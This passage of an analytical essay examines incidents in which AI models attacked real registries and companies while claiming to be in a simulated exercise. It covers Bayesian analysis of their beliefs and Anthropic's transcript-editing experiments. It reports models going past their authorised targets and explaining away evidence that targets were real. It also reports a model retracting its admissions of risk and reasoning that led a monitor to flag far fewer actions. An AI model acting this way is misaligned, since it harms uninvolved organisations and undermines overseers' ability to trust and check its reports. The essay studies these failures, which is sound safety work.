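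The models also had reason to expect a simulation because many of their training environments were simulated. Anthropic suggests that this may have biased them towards assuming a simulation whenever they were unsure. But an expectation that has usually been right isn't a bias just because it is wrong this time. A rational agent with these instructions and this history would also have interpreted single outputs differently from an instance that knew nothing about the exercise, so the gap between 79% and 1% doesn't by itself show that the model was irrational. Whether it was depends on how much evidence should have changed its mind.

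### How much evidence should have been enough

Suppose a model starts out 95% confident that its surroundings are simulated, which is odds of 19 to 1. It then observes a series of independent signs, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, each sign multiplies the odds that the internet is real by three, so after n signs

P(real) = 3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 19).

| Signs observed | Probability that the internet is real |
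|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 5 | 93% |

A model much more confident that it was in a simulation wouldn't need many more signs. If it started at 99.9%, seven signs would raise the probability that the internet was real to 69%.

Nobody measured the strength of the actual signs, and many of them weren't independent. A hundred web pages loaded over one connection mostly show that the connection reaches something very like the internet. Some signs also suggested a simulation. If the internal model had seen five signs of reality and two equally strong signs of a simulation, they would have left it at 59%, so it had some excuse for being unsure. The near-certainty of Mythos 5 is much harder to justify, because it never tested the question systematically and kept encountering things that few designers would put in an exercise, such as working email providers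 and security companies that scanned its package.

Mythos 5 could keep its belief by supposing that the simulation was better than it had thought. After finding real domains, it wrote that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". If a simulation is perfect, every observation is as likely inside it as on the real internet. The likelihood ratio for each sign is then one instead of three, so the odds stay at 19 to 1 however many signs the model finds.

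This defence works only if the whole 95% belonged to a perfect simulation from the start. The instructions made it likely that the model was in an ordinary exercise, with a few machines and some invented companies. They gave no particular support to a flawless copy of the internet, which hardly anyone could build. Suppose the model had assigned 94% to an ordinary simulation, 1% to a perfect one and 5% to the real internet. After five signs, the weights would be:

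- Ordinary simulation: 94
- Perfect simulation: 1 × 3⁵ = 243
- Real internet: 5 × 3⁵ = 1,215

The real internet now has a probability of 78%, the perfect simulation 16% and the ordinary one 6%. More evidence of the same kind would almost eliminate the ordinary simulation. But the real internet would remain exactly five times as likely as the perfect simulation, so its probability could never rise above 83%. The model could reasonably keep some doubt forever, but it couldn't reasonably shift its confidence from an ordinary simulation to a perfect one each time the evidence didn't fit the ordinary one.

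An observer who started out thinking a perfect copy was more likely would get a different answer, and the calculation can't be used to decide whose prior is better. But the package did reach fifteen outside systems, whatever prior an observer holds. People could also check this in ways the model couldn't, because the registry and the companies that the models attacked had their own evidence.

Even a model that was nearly certain of a simulation had to consider what would happen if it was wrong. Let p be the probability that the target is real, G the value of continuing if it isn't, and H the harm of continuing if it is. Going ahead makes sense only if

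(1 − p)G > pH.

In one of Anthropic's follow-up tests, Mythos 5 put the probability that the registry was real at 5%, just after writing that an attack on the real registry would not be acceptable. At 5%, it should have continued only if attacking the real registry was less than 19 times as bad as giving up an exercise. Someone can judge the attack this way while accepting the model's own probability, assuming only that the model cared about the harm as much as its words implied.

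### What changed the models' behaviour

Anthropic then tested how much the models' beliefs about their surroundings affected their actions. The researchers edited the transcript of a run, restarted the model from a chosen point, and compared what it did next with what it did when restarted from an unedited transcript.

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the package and added evidence that the internet was real, such as certificate details. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, much the same as with no added evidence or with evidence of a simulation. Adding the evidence at an earlier point, before the model had done anything harmful, made no significant difference to its actions either. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5's awareness of possible harm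 wasn't enough to deter it.

A model can write that a target might be real while thinking it very unlikely. In one of these runs, the model wrote that it was looking at the real index "or a very complete simulation" and that it would proceed regardless. When the researchers added a line stating that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. So the model wasn't wholly indifferent to whether its target was real. But if it needed to be certain before it would stop, it gave little weight to the risk.

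The researchers also found that Mythos 5's own recent activity influenced whether it stopped. They reminded the model that it could attack only the systems its task named. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and 40% after three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The reminder remained just as clear and visible, so a change in what the model knew can't easily explain the decline. Anthropic suspects that the momentum of the model's activity also affected how it interpreted new evidence.

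The internal model had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The rate fell to zero when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, and rose to 100% when they began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. The 5.5% rate may understate how often the model would eventually stop. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. But if whatever made it continue once would make it continue again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

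In another test, the researchers told the internal model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It always ended the exercise within four turns of discovering that its first target was gone. So it had attacked other systems at least partly because it had no approved way to leave.

Opus 4.7 responded to being denied permission but not to evidence that the company was real. With the transcript unedited, it acted on the real company's site in about 69% of runs, counting those in which it only read pages. Adding a registration record showing that the company had existed for years left the figure at about 67%. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and a direct prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero. This fits its mistake, since it already believed that the company was real. However, when Anthropic asked it what the system was,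 it gave an average probability of 25% that the system belonged to a real company unconnected with the exercise. A 25% chance of attacking an uninvolved company was a good reason to check, but Opus 4.7 questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of the new runs.

A separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives further reason to doubt that Mythos 5 would have behaved well if it had known the truth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports AISI's finding that the model continued its attack even after it repeatedly received information that its targets were real people unconnected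 with the test. In the PyPI experiments, by contrast, one explicit statement was enough to block the original plan. AISI also found that Mythos 5 often justified its actions by treating real targets as simulated, so a false belief may have made it easier for the model to attack real systems, though it could apparently do so without one.

### Whether the stated beliefs were sincere

A model can be wrong about its situation and still report its belief honestly. Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos 5 had reported its belief dishonestly. When the researchers described a question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the share of answers acknowledging possible real-world harm rose from 13% to 27%. That share was also lower just after dangerous actions (13%) than after other actions (17%), but a difference that small is weak evidence.

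When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real-world harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, it withdrew the admission and asserted that its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. The question contained no new evidence about whether the target was real, so it was a poor reason to change the estimate.

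Anthropic argues that because the model's answers contradicted each other, at least one of them can't be an honest report of its beliefs. This doesn't quite follow, because the second question may have changed what the model believed. Smith and colleagues point out that the apparent beliefs of language models change easily with the context. Similarly, a person who talks himself out of a doubt because it is inconvenient is reasoning badly, but he may be honest throughout.

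Evidence from inside the model might help distinguish self-deception from dishonesty. Anthropic examined 234 actions at which Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of them (19%), the tool's output indicated that the surroundings were real. In another test, signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

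Anthropic calls these results inconclusive, partly because the translating tool's output can contain made-up content. The word "real" is also ambiguous. One translation said that a real payment page had loaded, which could mean that the page worked as payment pages do, not that it was outside the simulation. Other translations described the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that these may simply describe the text accurately, since the model was in fact arguing that its surroundings were simulated. Christiano and colleagues' problem arises here too, because nobody has an independent way to check whether a translation is right.

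The internal model admitted its mistakes more readily. A questioner told it that it had accepted evidence of a simulation too easily and explained away evidence of reality, then asked whether this was biased. It conceded at least part of the charge every time, and in 28% of its answers it also reversed its position and accepted that the internet was real. The question was leading, and models often agree with the people questioning them, so the concessions may reflect that tendency as well as insight. In 225 of 300 answers it ruled out proceeding against a target it knew to be real, but in 210 of those it continued with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

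Armstrong and Mindermann's result explains part of the difficulty. An agent that wants to avoid harm but is mistaken about its situation can publish the package, and so can an agent that doesn't care about harm. The edited transcripts distinguish the two better than the original run does, because the mistaken agent should have become more cautious as signs of reality accumulated, while the indifferent agent should have ignored even an explicit statement that the situation was real. Mythos 5 did neither, and it may have had no settled belief that could be called sincere or insincere. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

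Whether or not the reasoning was sincere, it could mislead an observer. An automated monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it was given the actions alone, but only about 1% when it was also given the reasoning.

New tests can't easily settle the matter, because a safe test has to be a simulation. Anthropic built an artificial version of the exercise and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly treated something about the situation as fake. A correct conclusion can still come from bad reasoning, and in a related set of tests Anthropic scored the models for bias even though their targets were simulated. But if the simulation was recognizable, for instance because its messages were obviously machine-written, the model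 had good grounds for its belief. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's next models suspected that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

### How Anthropic's verdict changed

In July Anthropic wrote that its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were simulated. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In September Anthropic attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the open connection, and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models had said.

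| Question | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Were the targets real? | Yes | Yes |
| Did Mythos 5 believe they were simulated? | Yes | It repeatedly said so, perhaps not sincerely |
| Was that belief reasonable? | Arguably | No, its reasoning was biased |
| Was it a good sign that the internal model stopped? | Yes, though more testing was necessary | Perhaps it was luck |

Both accounts concluded that the internet was real, and that conclusion didn't depend on what the models thought. Anthropic changed its other verdicts mainly because of new evidence, such as the edited transcripts, and its standard of truth and rationality stayed the same. The first account relied on the models' written reasoning, while the second compared that reasoning with what the models did when the evidence given to them changed.

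One difference does reflect what the observers thought important. In July Anthropic emphasised that the attacks by Opus 4.7 had the most serious impact and that only this model had continued after learning that its target was probably real. In September it was most concerned about Mythos 5. The two rankings are compatible because the first is based mainly on the damage and the second mainly on what the behaviour implies about the model. A company whose data Opus 4.7 had downloaded might reasonably prefer the July ranking.

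Anthropic was judging its own products, and it relied heavily on language models to classify the answers, without checking all of the classifications by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. A METR review published in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate from that investigation. It assessed Anthropic's August risk report using only the report's text, so it doesn't confirm or refute the account of what the models believed.
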